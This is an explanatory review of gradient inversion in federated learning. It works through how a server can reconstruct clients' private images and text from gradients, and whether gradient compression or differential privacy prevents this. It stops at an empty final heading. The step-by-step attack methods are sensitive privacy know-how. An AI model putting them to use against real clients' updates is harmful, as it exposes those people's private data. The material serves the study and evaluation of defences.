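# Whether Differential Privacy and Gradient Compression Stop Gradient Inversion

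## Federated learning and how a gradient reveals its training data

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or institutions that hold them. Each participant, or client, computes how the model should change to fit its own data and sends that change to a central server, which combines the changes from many clients and updates the model. In the simplest version, the client sends a gradient, which has one number for each model parameter and gives the rate at which the model's error on the client's data would rise if that parameter increased. Gradient inversion reconstructs training examples from the gradient or update computed on them, so it can expose data that the client never sent directly.

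Clients have two defences that need little computation. They can add random noise to the gradient, as differential privacy does, or compress the gradient and send only part of it. For some years both seemed to defeat the known attacks. Then attackers began to tailor their methods to the defence being used, and some trained models on auxiliary data (data resembling the private data) to undo it. Papers also differ in what they count as a working defence. A theorem can limit every possible attacker, while an experiment shows only that particular attacks failed. The risk in a realistic training run has to be assessed separately, because conditions there are usually harder for the attacker than in the laboratory.

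### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where typed messages and photographs are useful for training but too private to collect. At the start of each round, the server sends the current parameters w to a random fraction of the clients. Each chosen client computes an update on its own data and returns it. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and the next round starts from the new parameters.

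A client can compute its update in two ways. Under federated SGD (FedSGD), client k sends the average gradient g_k over its n_k examples, and the server moves the parameters w to w − η Σ (n_k/n) g_k, where n is the total number of examples and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Under federated averaging (FedAvg), the client takes many such steps itself, using small batches and making several passes through its data (epochs), and sends only the final parameters. A client with 50 images, batches of five and ten epochs takes 100 steps before it sends anything. Clients do this much work between uploads because bandwidth is limited. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 MB per second or less, which made uploading a much tighter constraint than computing on the phone.

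On privacy, they argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. But they warned in a footnote that if the model's inputs are word counts, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. They expected the summed gradients of a dense neural network to be harder to attack, though they said attacks were still possible.

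### What the server sees

The attacker in most of this research is the server. It has the parameters it sent out and the update it received; under FedAvg, it subtracts one from the other to get the total change. It also has the model's architecture, the shape of the inputs and the number of examples. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, treat all this as basic information and rank any further information by how hard it is to get. General facts about images, such as their smoothness, are easy to get. The client's data distribution, training settings and batch-normalisation statistics are harder. Batch-normalisation layers rescale a network's internal values by the mean and variance of the current batch.

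A cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation can hide individual updates and show the server only their sum. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) points out that the server can still attack the sum. It must then deal with the examples of many clients at once.

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol and tries to learn private data from what it receives. A malicious server also tampers with the model. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) calls reconstruction nearly trivial once the server may change the architecture, since it can put a fully connected layer at the front of the network, where inputs leak exactly. Even with an honest architecture, a malicious server can choose parameters that pass the image through unchanged, or swap two rows of the final layer so that the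 client computes a large and informative gradient for the wrong label. Du and colleagues respond that clients could easily detect most such tampering, though this may hold only for clients that check for it. Most work on defences assumes an honest-but-curious server. Its negative results are more robust than its positive ones, because a malicious server can do everything an honest one can, so a defence that fails against the honest server also fails against the malicious one.

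### The exact leak in a fully connected layer

Some gradients contain the input in plain form. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) pointed out that an honest-but-curious server may learn local data from such gradients. Their argument uses only the chain rule.

A unit in a fully connected layer computes z = w·x + b, where x is the input vector, w the weights and b the bias. The error signal δ = ∂L/∂z is the rate at which the loss L changes with z. Raising w_j by a small amount raises z by x_j times that amount, so ∂L/∂w_j = δx_j. Raising b raises z by the same amount, so ∂L/∂b = δ. The client sends both derivatives, and dividing the first by the second gives x_j.

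If the input is (0.2, 0.7) and the error signal δ is 0.5, the weight gradient is (0.10, 0.35) and the bias gradient is 0.5. The server can recover the input by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient, since 0.10/0.5 = 0.2 and 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. This requires no search and no knowledge of typical inputs. It only requires a non-zero δ, and in a layer with hundreds of units, one unit that meets this condition is enough.

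Geiping and colleagues extended the result to networks that begin with several fully connected layers. The server can work back through these layers to the network's input if at least one of them has a bias and each has some non-zero error signal. Image classifiers, however, usually begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and end with a fully connected layer. Applying the division to that last layer recovers the features it receives. These reveal a lot about the image, but an attacker needs another method to recover the pixels.

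### Searching for an input with the right gradient

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, turned the problem into a search, now known as gradient matching. The server has the model, so it can compute the gradient of any input it likes. It looks for the input x′ and label y′ whose gradient comes closest to the observed gradient g:

minimise over x′ and y′: ‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖²

The procedure is short.

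1. Fill a dummy image and a dummy label with random noise.
2. Compute their gradient at the parameters the client used.
3. Measure the squared distance between that gradient and g.
4. Differentiate the distance with respect to the dummy image and label, and move both in the direction that reduces it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the distance stops falling.

Unlike ordinary training, gradient inversion keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the data until their gradient matches the observed one. The attacker hopes that only the true input will match. This is somewhat plausible because a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 unknown values, and even a small classifier has more than ten thousand parameters, each supplying an equation. But the equations are non-linear, and the search can stall. Two different images can also have the same gradient, such as zero in a well-trained network, and then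 no attacker can tell them apart from their gradients.

Zhu and colleagues recovered near-copies of digits, small photographs and faces. They did the same for sentences by searching over the numerical vectors that represent words and then taking the nearest word. The conditions favored the attack. Step 4 needs second derivatives because it differentiates a gradient, so they replaced the usual ReLU activation (which sets negative values to zero) with a smooth sigmoid. All the networks also had random, untrained weights.

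*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that an attacker can read a single example's label directly from the gradient, without the search over labels, which often went wrong. A classifier outputs a probability p_i for each class. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the error signal at output i is p_i for every wrong class and p_i − 1 for the right one, so only the right class has a negative error signal. For example, if the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the second class is correct, the error signals are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3. The weight gradient for each output is its error signal times the layer's input. After a ReLU or sigmoid, that input has no negative entries, so the nonzero entries of the gradient the client sends have the same sign as the error signal. Over 1,000 runs on each of three datasets, this rule found the label every time, while the joint search found it in between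 79% and 90% of runs.

Geiping and colleagues then brought the attack to realistic networks, with ReLU activations and trained weights, and to full-size photographs. They reasoned that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the model already fits the example, while its direction carries the information about content. Their objective therefore compares directions only:

minimise over x′: 1 − cos(∇L(x′, y), g) + α·TV(x′)

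The first two terms are zero when the gradients point the same way. TV is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is small for a natural picture and large for static. The TV term is a prior, which represents what the attacker knows about likely inputs before seeing the gradient, and α sets its weight. They also changed the optimiser to keep only the sign of each derivative in step 4. Huang and colleagues later found that the attack assumes the attacker has the true labels, and that the published code also supplies the private batch's normalisation statistics. Both make the attack easier. Without the statistics, they could not recover a recognisable image when they attacked a single high-resolution photograph.

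Attacks have since expanded to larger batches, language models and leakage that builds up over several rounds, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

### Scoring a reconstruction

Whether an attack counts as successful depends partly on how reconstruction quality is measured. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between reconstructed and true pixel values. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses MSE on a logarithmic scale where higher is better. For pixels between 0 and 1, it is 10·log₁₀(1/MSE) decibels. Zhu and colleagues report an MSE below 0.03 on all their image datasets, and an MSE of 0.03 corresponds to a PSNR of about 15.2 dB.

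Both measures compare images pixel by pixel, so a perfect copy shifted sideways by a few pixels can score badly. Two other measures are designed to better reflect what a viewer would notice. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small patches, and equals 1 for identical images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a network already trained on photographs and measures the distance between its internal responses, so a lower score means a closer match.

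For text, *Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses token accuracy and ROUGE. Token accuracy is the share of positions at which the recovered token (a word or piece of a word) is correct. ROUGE measures overlap between the two texts: ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. If the private sentence is "the dog bit the man" and the attack returns "the man bit the dog", ROUGE-1 is 100% even though the meaning has changed, while ROUGE-2 is 75% and both ROUGE-L and token accuracy are 60%.

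Reconstruction scores need a baseline, and the natural one is the prior-only guess, the best reconstruction an attacker can make without the gradient. For squared error, the best fixed guess is the average image, and its expected error is the variance of the pixels. CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs used in much of this work, has standard deviations of about 0.247, 0.243 and 0.262 in its red, green and blue channels when pixels run from 0 to 1. Their squares average 0.063, so a flat image in the dataset's mean colour scores an MSE of about 0.06, or 12 dB, without any attack. (Some CIFAR-10 code uses figures near 0.20 instead. These average the spread within each image and leave out the differences between images, so the baseline they give is too low. They are still useful for estimating the score of an attacker who learned only the average colour of each image, which would be a little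 over 0.04.) An attacker who has read the label can do slightly better than the average image by guessing the average picture of that class. The equivalent for text is to guess common words, which in English gets a few per cent of positions right.

The baseline changes how some published results look. Geiping and colleagues compared the earlier objective (squared distance, with the L-BFGS optimiser) with their own on 100 CIFAR-10 images, and report these mean PSNRs in decibels:

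| Network attacked | Squared distance, L-BFGS | Cosine with total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Small sigmoid network, untrained | 46.25 | 18.00 |
| Small sigmoid network, trained | 13.24 | 18.08 |
| ResNet20-4, untrained | 10.29 | 19.83 |
| ResNet20-4, trained | 6.90 | 13.95 |

The older attack is nearly perfect in the setting that suited it, but on the trained ResNet its PSNR falls to 6.90 dB, an MSE of about 0.2. A flat grey image would have a much lower error. Once an attack's error passes the prior-only level, any further rise reflects how badly the attack has failed, so an MSE of 0.15 is not evidence that a defence protects better than one with an MSE of 0.06.

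The newer attack scored 13.95 dB on the same network, only about 2 dB above the flat guess. Yet Geiping and colleagues found its images recognisable, and better to look at than those from the untrained ResNet, which scored six decibels higher. A reconstruction with high pixel error can therefore still visibly reveal the training image.

They also tested the method's components separately, though only on ten images and a trained ResNet-18. The full method reached 20.12 dB. Going back to squared distance lowered this by 5 dB, and going back to L-BFGS lowered it by 15 dB. Removing total variation lowered it by 0.16 dB, well within measurement error. An undefended gradient apparently holds so much information about the images that a crude prior like total variation adds almost nothing.

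### Why batches and local steps make it harder

So far, the client has used one example and taken one step. Suppose it adds a second example, with input (0.9, 0.1) and error signal 0.3. The weight gradients now sum to (0.37, 0.38) and the bias gradients to 0.8. Dividing the first sum by the second gives (0.46, 0.48), a blend that matches neither input.

Blended inputs can sometimes be recovered. Each unit in the layer mixes the same inputs in different proportions, and *SPEAR* (2024) shows how to separate them exactly in fully connected ReLU networks. For a batch of b examples, the weight gradient is a matrix of rank at most b. This lets the server find the space the inputs span, but it needs more information to find the inputs themselves. ReLU provides that information by switching units off, which makes about half of each example's error signals exactly zero in an untrained network. Wrong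 separations produce few zeros, so the server can recognise a correct one. The attack picks b − 1 rows of the factored gradient at random, computes the one direction that gives zero on all of them, and keeps it if it also gives zero on many other rows. Each draw works for a given example with probability about 1/2^(b−1). At b = 25, roughly one draw in 670,000 works for any of the examples, and a graphics processor can make that many draws in about a minute. The expected number of draws grows exponentially with batch size, so the method soon becomes impractical.

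Gradient matching degrades more gradually as the batch grows. A larger batch adds unknowns but no equations, and because the examples can appear in any order, a batch of N has N! equally good solutions that pull the search in different directions. Zhu and colleagues got round this by updating one dummy image at a time, but still reached only batches of eight and images of 64 × 64 pixels. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on the error that grows with the square root of batch size times image size. The proof assumes a strongly convex objective, which has a single lowest point. Gradient matching on a neural network does not have such an objective, so the bound is better read as a guide to the trend. Labels also become harder to recover, because the sign rule needs a separate gradient for each example. Later work extended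 the rule to batches, but Huang and colleagues note that it does not reveal how many images share a class.

Gradient inversion can expose some images in a batch more than others. From the averaged gradient of 100 images, Geiping and colleagues recovered mostly unrecognizable images, but the object was clearly visible in a handful. Judged by its average score, the attack would count as a failure, even though it exposed some clients' pictures.

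Multiple local steps also make inversion harder. After a single step, the server can recover the gradient by dividing the change in parameters by the learning rate. After two steps, the same division gives the sum of two gradients, and the client computed the second at parameters the server never saw. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) identifies two further obstacles. The server does not know which examples went into which batch, and label inference fails because the parameters it relies on keep changing. Geiping and colleagues had found that 100 local steps on one image did not worsen the reconstruction, but they used a learning rate of 0.0001, at which the parameters barely change.

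Dimitrov and colleagues attack the harder case by simulating the client's entire local training on dummy images, comparing the final parameters with the ones the client sent, and differentiating back through every step. Because the client reuses the same data in each epoch, an extra term penalises differences between the sets of dummy images used in different epochs, ignoring their order. They estimate the labels by interpolating between the starting and final parameters. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, the attack recovered more than 45% of the images of a client that trained for ten epochs of ten batches of five images, compared with less than 10% for the baseline.

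The imitation needs the client's learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. Du and colleagues think the server typically cannot obtain these. That seems doubtful for the standard algorithm, in which every client uses the same settings and the server coordinates the training. But a client that chose its own settings and kept them secret would deprive the attack of information it needs.

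## Gradient compression: what it removes and what it leaves

The attacks described so far used the full gradient. But clients often compress the gradient before sending it to the server, by pruning small entries, keeping only signs, or rounding values to a few levels.

Engineers developed these methods to save bandwidth. In *QSGD*, Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues (2016) wanted many processors to train one network without losing most of their time to exchanging gradients. On 16 graphics processors, their rounding scheme cut the communication time of AlexNet, an image classifier, by a factor of four, and the network reached its top accuracy 2.5 times as fast. *Deep Gradient Compression* (2017) reports a similar gain from pruning, which let 64 machines on a slow network train AlexNet more than 40 times as fast as one machine. Ordinary training was about 30 times as fast on a network with ten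 times the bandwidth. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* that these methods were not designed for privacy, so any protection is a side effect.

### Three compressors on one gradient

Take a gradient with five entries, g = (0.4, −0.7, 0.1, −0.3, 0.5). Its squares sum to 1, so its length ‖g‖ is 1.

Magnitude pruning, also known as top-k, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero:

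top_k(g)_i = g_i if |g_i| is among the k largest, and 0 otherwise

With k = 2, the client keeps only −0.7 and 0.5, which account for 74% of the gradient's squared length. Papers usually give the share of entries removed, so "99% pruning" means the client keeps one entry in a hundred.

Sign compression keeps the direction of each entry and drops its size:

sign(g)_i = +1 if g_i > 0, and −1 if g_i < 0

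Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, compare keeping only the sign of each gradient entry to throwing away the exponent and mantissa of a 32-bit number. In their scheme, the server also replies with one bit per parameter, the majority vote of the signs it received.

Quantization rounds each entry to one of a few levels. In the version of Alistarh and colleagues, the levels are 0, 1/s, 2/s and so on up to 1, as fractions of the gradient's length, and the rounding is random:

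Q_s(g_i) = ‖g‖ · sign(g_i) · ξ_i

If |g_i|/‖g‖ lies between ℓ/s and (ℓ+1)/s, then ξ_i takes the upper value with probability s|g_i|/‖g‖ − ℓ and the lower value otherwise. Every entry therefore keeps its true value on average. For example, with s = 2 the levels are 0, 0.5 and 1, and a normalized entry of 0.4 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, which averages to 0.4.

| Method | What the server receives |
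|---|---|
| No compression | (0.4, −0.7, 0.1, −0.3, 0.5) |
| Top-k, k = 2 | (0, −0.7, 0, 0, 0.5) |
| Sign | (1, −1, 1, −1, 1) |
| Random quantization, s = 2 (most likely result) | (0.5, −0.5, 0, −0.5, 0.5) |

Many pruning schemes use error compensation, in which the client stores the part of the gradient it dropped and adds it to its next gradient. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which this allowed compression by a factor of more than 300 with no loss of accuracy. Error compensation matters for privacy because some of the dropped information still reaches the server, later and mixed with newer gradients.

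### How many bits remain

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three 8-bit colour values each, or 24,576 raw bits. Wu and colleagues attacked two classifiers trained on such images, a LeNet with about 15,000 parameters and a ResNet20 with about 270,000. The signs of the LeNet gradient can carry up to about 15,000 bits, roughly 60% of the image's raw size, and those of the ResNet20 gradient up to about 270,000 bits, roughly eleven times the raw size.

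Pruning reveals both the values and the positions of the surviving entries to the server, so the calculation must count both. At 99% pruning, 150 of LeNet's 15,000 gradient entries remain, and their values take 4,800 bits at 32 bits each. There are about 2 to the power 1,200 ways to choose their positions, so the positions add at most about 1,200 bits.

| Message | LeNet, bits | ResNet20, bits |
|---|---|---|
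| Full gradient, 32 bits per entry | 480,000 | 8,640,000 |
| Random quantization, about 2.8 bits per entry | 42,000 | 756,000 |
| Signs | 15,000 | 270,000 |
| 99% pruning: values | 4,800 | 86,400 |
| 99% pruning: positions | 1,200 | 21,800 |
| 99% pruning: total | 6,000 | 108,200 |

Alistarh and colleagues prove that 2.8 bits per entry is an upper bound on the expected message length in one setting of their scheme. The sign counts assume that exact zeros also get a + or a −. If the client sends zero as a third symbol, the maximum rises to about 1.6 bits per entry.

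All these figures are upper limits on the information a message could carry, not measurements of how much it reveals about the image. The 270,000 signs from ResNet20 all come from one image and one label, so they cannot contain more information about the image than the image does, and they may contain far less.

In a fully connected first layer, the signs of the weight gradients can carry far less information than their number suggests. Each weight gradient is δx_j, the unit's error signal times the input. Pixel values are not negative, so every non-zero weight gradient of a unit has the same sign as δ. If no pixel is exactly zero, a layer with 100 units and 3,072 inputs sends 307,200 signs that carry at most 100 bits. Sign compression also prevents an attacker from recovering the exact input by dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient. In the earlier example, the weight gradient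 (0.10, 0.35) and the bias gradient 0.5 all become +1, so the division gives 1 for both pixels. The signs still depend on the image, but only indirectly, through its effect on the error signals.

If the client instead prunes this layer's gradient, dropping the 0.10 and keeping the other two numbers, the server can still compute the second pixel exactly, as 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. It can also infer that the first pixel is at most 0.7, because the dropped entry was no larger than 0.35.

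A ceiling below 24,576 bits does not make an image safe either, because natural images are highly regular and an attacker has to learn far less than their raw size suggests. Sixteen bits are enough to single out one of the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10. The ceiling also applies to only one upload, and a client may send a new message about the same images in every round. For ResNet20, the bit count therefore rules out the simplest argument for compression, that too little is left to describe the image. For a heavily pruned LeNet gradient, it shows only that no attacker could recover 24,576 arbitrary bits exactly, which is more than an attack on photographs requires.

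### Why compression seemed to protect

The belief that compression protects against gradient inversion goes back to the first gradient matching paper, in which Zhu and colleagues pruned between 1% and 70% of the gradient and attacked what was left. Pruning up to 10% had almost no effect on the attack. At 20% the recovered images had obvious artefacts, and beyond that they were unrecognisable. Existing compression methods already removed more than 99% of the entries without hurting accuracy, so Zhu and colleagues concluded that compression was a practical way to prevent the leak. Pruning looked much better than adding noise, which lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points when it was strong enough to stop the same attack.

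In their tests of lower precision, two 16-bit formats did not stop the attack. Rounding to 8-bit integers did, but accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, fell from 76.3% to 53.7%. That loss is probably due more to the particular rounding method than to low precision itself, because Bernstein and colleagues matched the accuracy of a standard optimiser on large image networks with one bit per gradient entry. Eight bits per parameter still hold a great deal of information about a small picture, so the attack may have failed only because it is fragile.

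Huang and colleagues repeated the pruning test with Geiping and colleagues' stronger attack. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked 50 images, one at a time and in batches. A higher LPIPS score means a worse reconstruction.

| Share pruned | Test accuracy | Mean LPIPS, one image | Mean LPIPS, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.37% | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 93.19% | 0.19 | 0.46 |
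| 70% | 93.01% | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 90.57% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 95% | 89.92% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 99% | 88.61% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 99.9% | 83.58% | 0.52 | 0.63 |

With 70% of the gradient pruned, a single image could be reconstructed almost as well as from the full gradient. Images were still recognisable at 90%, and Huang and colleagues judged that a safe level might be 99.9% or more, which would lower accuracy by about ten points. For handwritten digits and a smaller network, they put the safe level at 99.99%. (They credit Zhu and colleagues with a threshold of 70%, but Zhu and colleagues reported about 20%, and 70% was the most they tested.) By this measure, pruning 95% of the gradient protected a single image slightly less than placing it in a batch of 32 without pruning.

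Huang and colleagues gave the attacker every advantage in these tests, including the private labels and batch-normalisation statistics that they had found the attack to depend on. A real server may have neither, so the attack could be weaker in practice. They therefore also tested an attacker who knows the labels but has to estimate the statistics during the search, guided by the averages over all the training data. For batches of 32, this raised the mean LPIPS by at most 0.05 at any pruning level. Assuming that the attacker knows the statistics therefore made little difference for small pruned images, although it had mattered a lot for a large photograph. The assumption is also realistic for networks without batch-normalisation layers, which have no such statistics to hide.

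They still concluded that known attacks could be defended against with only a minor loss of accuracy. When they combined 90% pruning with InstaHide, which mixes each training image with others and randomly flips the signs of its pixels, images reconstructed from batches of 32 were almost unrecognisable, and accuracy fell by about seven points. They explained the effect of pruning by comparing it to sketching, a family of methods that shrink a vector so that the original is usually hard to recover. But an attacker can find an image without recovering the original gradient, and many fewer numbers may be enough to do so.

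### Why ordinary gradient matching fails

A client that prunes its gradient sets most of the entries to zero before sending it to the server. Gradient matching then compares this pruned gradient with the candidate's gradient, which is nonzero in nearly every position, so the true input no longer gives the best match.

In the running example, the server receives (0, −0.7, 0, 0, 0.5). The true input has the gradient (0.4, −0.7, 0.1, −0.3, 0.5), and its squared distance from the received vector is 0.26. Suppose a wrong input has the gradient (0, −0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5). Its squared distance is only 0.03, so the search moves towards the wrong input. Cosine similarity is also higher for the wrong input (0.98) than for the true one (0.86). The received vector is still enough to tell them apart if each candidate's gradient is pruned in the same way before comparing, which gives a squared distance of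 0 for the true input and 0.01 for the wrong one.

Sign compression causes a similar problem. The true gradient is at squared distance 2.0 from its sign vector (1, −1, 1, −1, 1), but doubling its length reduces this to 1.0. The search therefore favours inputs whose gradients are too long and have entries too similar in size. Cosine matching removes the error in length but still favours entries of equal size.

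Random quantization hinders the attacker less in this respect. Because the rounding is correct on average, the expected squared distance between the quantized gradient and any candidate gradient is the candidate's squared distance to the true gradient plus a constant, so the true input still has the lowest expected score. But the attacker sees only one draw, and the rounding error can be very large. With a single non-zero level and 15,000 parameters, the bound that Alistarh and colleagues prove allows an expected squared error of up to 122 times the squared length of the gradient.

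Zhu and colleagues noticed the mismatch themselves, writing that pruning makes the gradients harder to match, but they took this as a sign of protection. Later measurements suggest that much of the failure came from the objective. Wu and colleagues ran the attack of Geiping and colleagues on single CIFAR-10 images and LeNet, with small changes to fit each defence. Even so, its mean squared error rose from 0.022 without a defence to 0.116 with signs and 0.138 with 99% pruning. Both defended scores are worse than the prior-only guess of about 0.06, so the search went wrong and the scores cannot be used to measure how much information was left.

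In *SVDefense*, Luo, Yau and Song (2025) tested this more directly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 90% of the gradient pruned, the ordinary attack reached a PSNR of 12.9 dB, not far above the roughly 10 dB of a flat grey image. When they also pruned the gradient of the attacker's candidate image in the same positions, the attack reached 36.1 dB, close to a perfect copy, so the remaining tenth of the gradient still held nearly all the information about the digits. An attacker can identify the pruned positions because the client's message has zeros there.

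### Why deterministic compression carries no guarantee

The standard guarantee against every possible attacker is differential privacy (DP). A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the two datasets produce nearly the same distribution of outputs, so an observer can hardly tell which one the client holds.

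Top-k and sign compression are deterministic. Suppose D and D′ differ in one record and this flips a single sign, so that D always produces the message c and D′ always produces a different message. If S contains only c, the left side of the inequality is 1 and the probability on the right is 0, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ δ. No finite ε changes this, and δ = 1 gives no privacy guarantee. A deterministic compressor could avoid this result only by sending the same message for every pair of datasets that differ in one record, which would make the message useless for training.

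The proof shows only that an observer can tell some pairs of datasets apart, which is much easier than reconstructing an image. So deterministic compression might resist every practical attack and still have no DP guarantee.

Random rounding alone does not provide a meaningful differential privacy guarantee. With levels 0, 0.5 and 1, an entry of 0.4 becomes 0 with probability 0.2, while an entry of 0.7 can never become 0. A received 0 therefore rules out 0.7, and δ must be at least 0.2 whatever ε is. If ten entries differ in this way, the chance that at least one of them reveals which dataset was used is 89%. The scheme of Alistarh and colleagues also has a more basic flaw, because it sends the gradient's length as a 32-bit number without randomizing it. Two datasets whose gradients differ in length can be distinguished from that number alone.

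In *Randomized Quantization is All You Need for Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, Youn, Ziani and colleagues (2023) show how to make quantization differentially private. The client limits each gradient entry to a fixed range, and the outermost quantization levels lie outside that range. For each entry, the client then keeps a random subset of the inner levels and rounds at random to one of the two nearest remaining levels. Any value in the range can end up at any level, so no output rules out an input, and Youn, Ziani and colleagues prove a finite ε for a single entry. However, the client treats each entry separately, so the ε for a whole gradient can grow with the number of parameters.

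*Compressed Distributed Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization with Differential Privacy* (Xie, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives a transformation that makes a broad class of compressors satisfy (0, δ)-DP without separate noise. This means the probability of any set of outputs differs by at most δ between neighboring datasets. If δ is 0.1, an observer guessing which of two equally likely neighboring datasets was used is right at most 55% of the time. A client that sends ordinary pruned gradients or signs, without the transformation, does not have this guarantee.

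## Gaussian noise and differential privacy: which noise carries a guarantee

Random noise can give a client a privacy guarantee that compression lacks, but only if the client first limits the length of its gradient. The strength of the guarantee depends on the size of the noise relative to that limit, and the noise levels in many attack experiments guarantee almost no privacy.

### What ε and δ promise

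In differential privacy, ε limits how far an output can shift an observer's odds between two neighbouring datasets. If δ is zero and the observer starts with even odds, the output can shift them to at most 2.7 to 1 at ε = 1 and about 3,000 to 1 at ε = 8. A small positive δ, often 0.00001, allows for rare outputs that reveal more. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, use a common scale on which an ε of up to 1 is strong, up to 10 is reasonable and anything higher is weak. They add that only custom and the record of past attacks support the upper two tiers.

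The differential privacy guarantee still holds after any later computation on the output, including computation by models trained on auxiliary data. But what it limits is how well an attacker can tell two datasets apart. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attaxonomy* that it most naturally limits an attacker who knows every other record and wants to learn whether one particular record is present. Bounding how well an attacker can reconstruct a record requires further theorems.

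Neighbouring datasets can differ in one record or in all the data of one client. In *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition*, Pelikan, Azam and colleagues (2023) prefer the second definition because each client holds many examples. If all 500 photographs on a phone show the same face, a separate guarantee for each photograph does little to hide the face.

### Clipping and the Gaussian mechanism

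Clipping scales a gradient down if it is longer than a fixed bound C:

clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

With C = 0.5, clipping shrinks the earlier gradient (0.4, −0.7, 0.1, −0.3, 0.5), which has length 1, to (0.2, −0.35, 0.05, −0.15, 0.25) without changing its direction. The attack of Geiping and colleagues compares only directions, so clipping a single gradient without adding noise does nothing to stop it.

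Clipping limits the sensitivity Δ, the largest distance between the outputs of two neighbouring datasets before any noise is added. If neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one client's data, the clipped gradient can at most change from a vector of norm C to its opposite, so Δ = 2C. If they differ by adding or removing a contribution, Δ = C. Papers that define neighbours differently can therefore report different values of ε for the same noise.

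The Gaussian mechanism adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every entry. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, proved that it satisfies (ε, δ)-DP exactly when

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. Only the ratio Δ/σ enters the formula, so a value of σ means nothing until C is known. The number of parameters does not enter at all.

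The same analysis shows why clipping is necessary. Balle and Wang measure privacy loss as the logarithm of how much more likely an output is under one dataset than under the other. If the two gradients lie a distance D apart, the loss averages D²/2σ². With σ = 0.1, that is 200 for D = 2 and 20,000 for D = 20. If D is unbounded, so is the loss, and no finite ε holds for any δ below 1. Akarma, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, likewise warn that noise without clipping gives no reliable guarantee. D can be bounded without clipping, for example when a network's weights are fixed and its input pixels lie between 0 and 1, which limits the gradient's length. But that limit changes with the weights and may be too large to give a useful ε.

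*Gradient-Leakage Resilient Federated Learning* (2021) notes that a small clipping bound C keeps the noise small but distorts the updates, and suggests setting C to the median length of the unclipped updates. Because gradients shrink during training, *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2023) scales the noise to the longest clipped gradient in the current batch. This weakens the argument for privacy, since the size of the noise now depends on the private data. If one record's clipped gradient is ten times as long as the others, it makes the noise ten times as large, and an observer with 15,000 noisy entries can measure the noise level to within about 1%. The paper's proof also assumes a strongly convex objective, which neural networks do not have.

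### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD applies clipping and noise inside training. In the version Bourne and Allison analyse, a step works as follows.

1. Draw a random batch, including each record independently with probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each of these gradients to length C.
4. Add them up, and add Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters.

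Suppose C = 1 and three examples have the gradients (0.3, 0.4), (1.2, −1.6) and (0, 3). Clipping leaves the first unchanged and shortens the other two to (0.6, −0.8) and (0, 1). The sum is (0.9, 0.6). If the noise is (−0.8, 1.5), the noisy sum is (0.1, 2.1) and the average is about (0.03, 0.7), far from the (0.3, 0.2) it would be without noise. With 3,000 similar examples, the sum would be about a thousand times as long but the noise would be the same size, so it would barely change the average.

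This improvement depends on clipping each example separately. *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes and attacks a client-side method in which the client computes one gradient for the whole batch, clips it once, adds noise and uploads the result. Replacing one record might then reverse the clipped gradient, however large the batch is. The noise therefore has to hide the whole batch, so the guarantee covers all of it.

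Some methods are named after DP-SGD but do not add its noise. In *Differential Privacy*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025) compared DP-SGD with a variant based on a regularisation term. The variant kept the model accurate but failed to stop reconstruction.

### Who adds the noise

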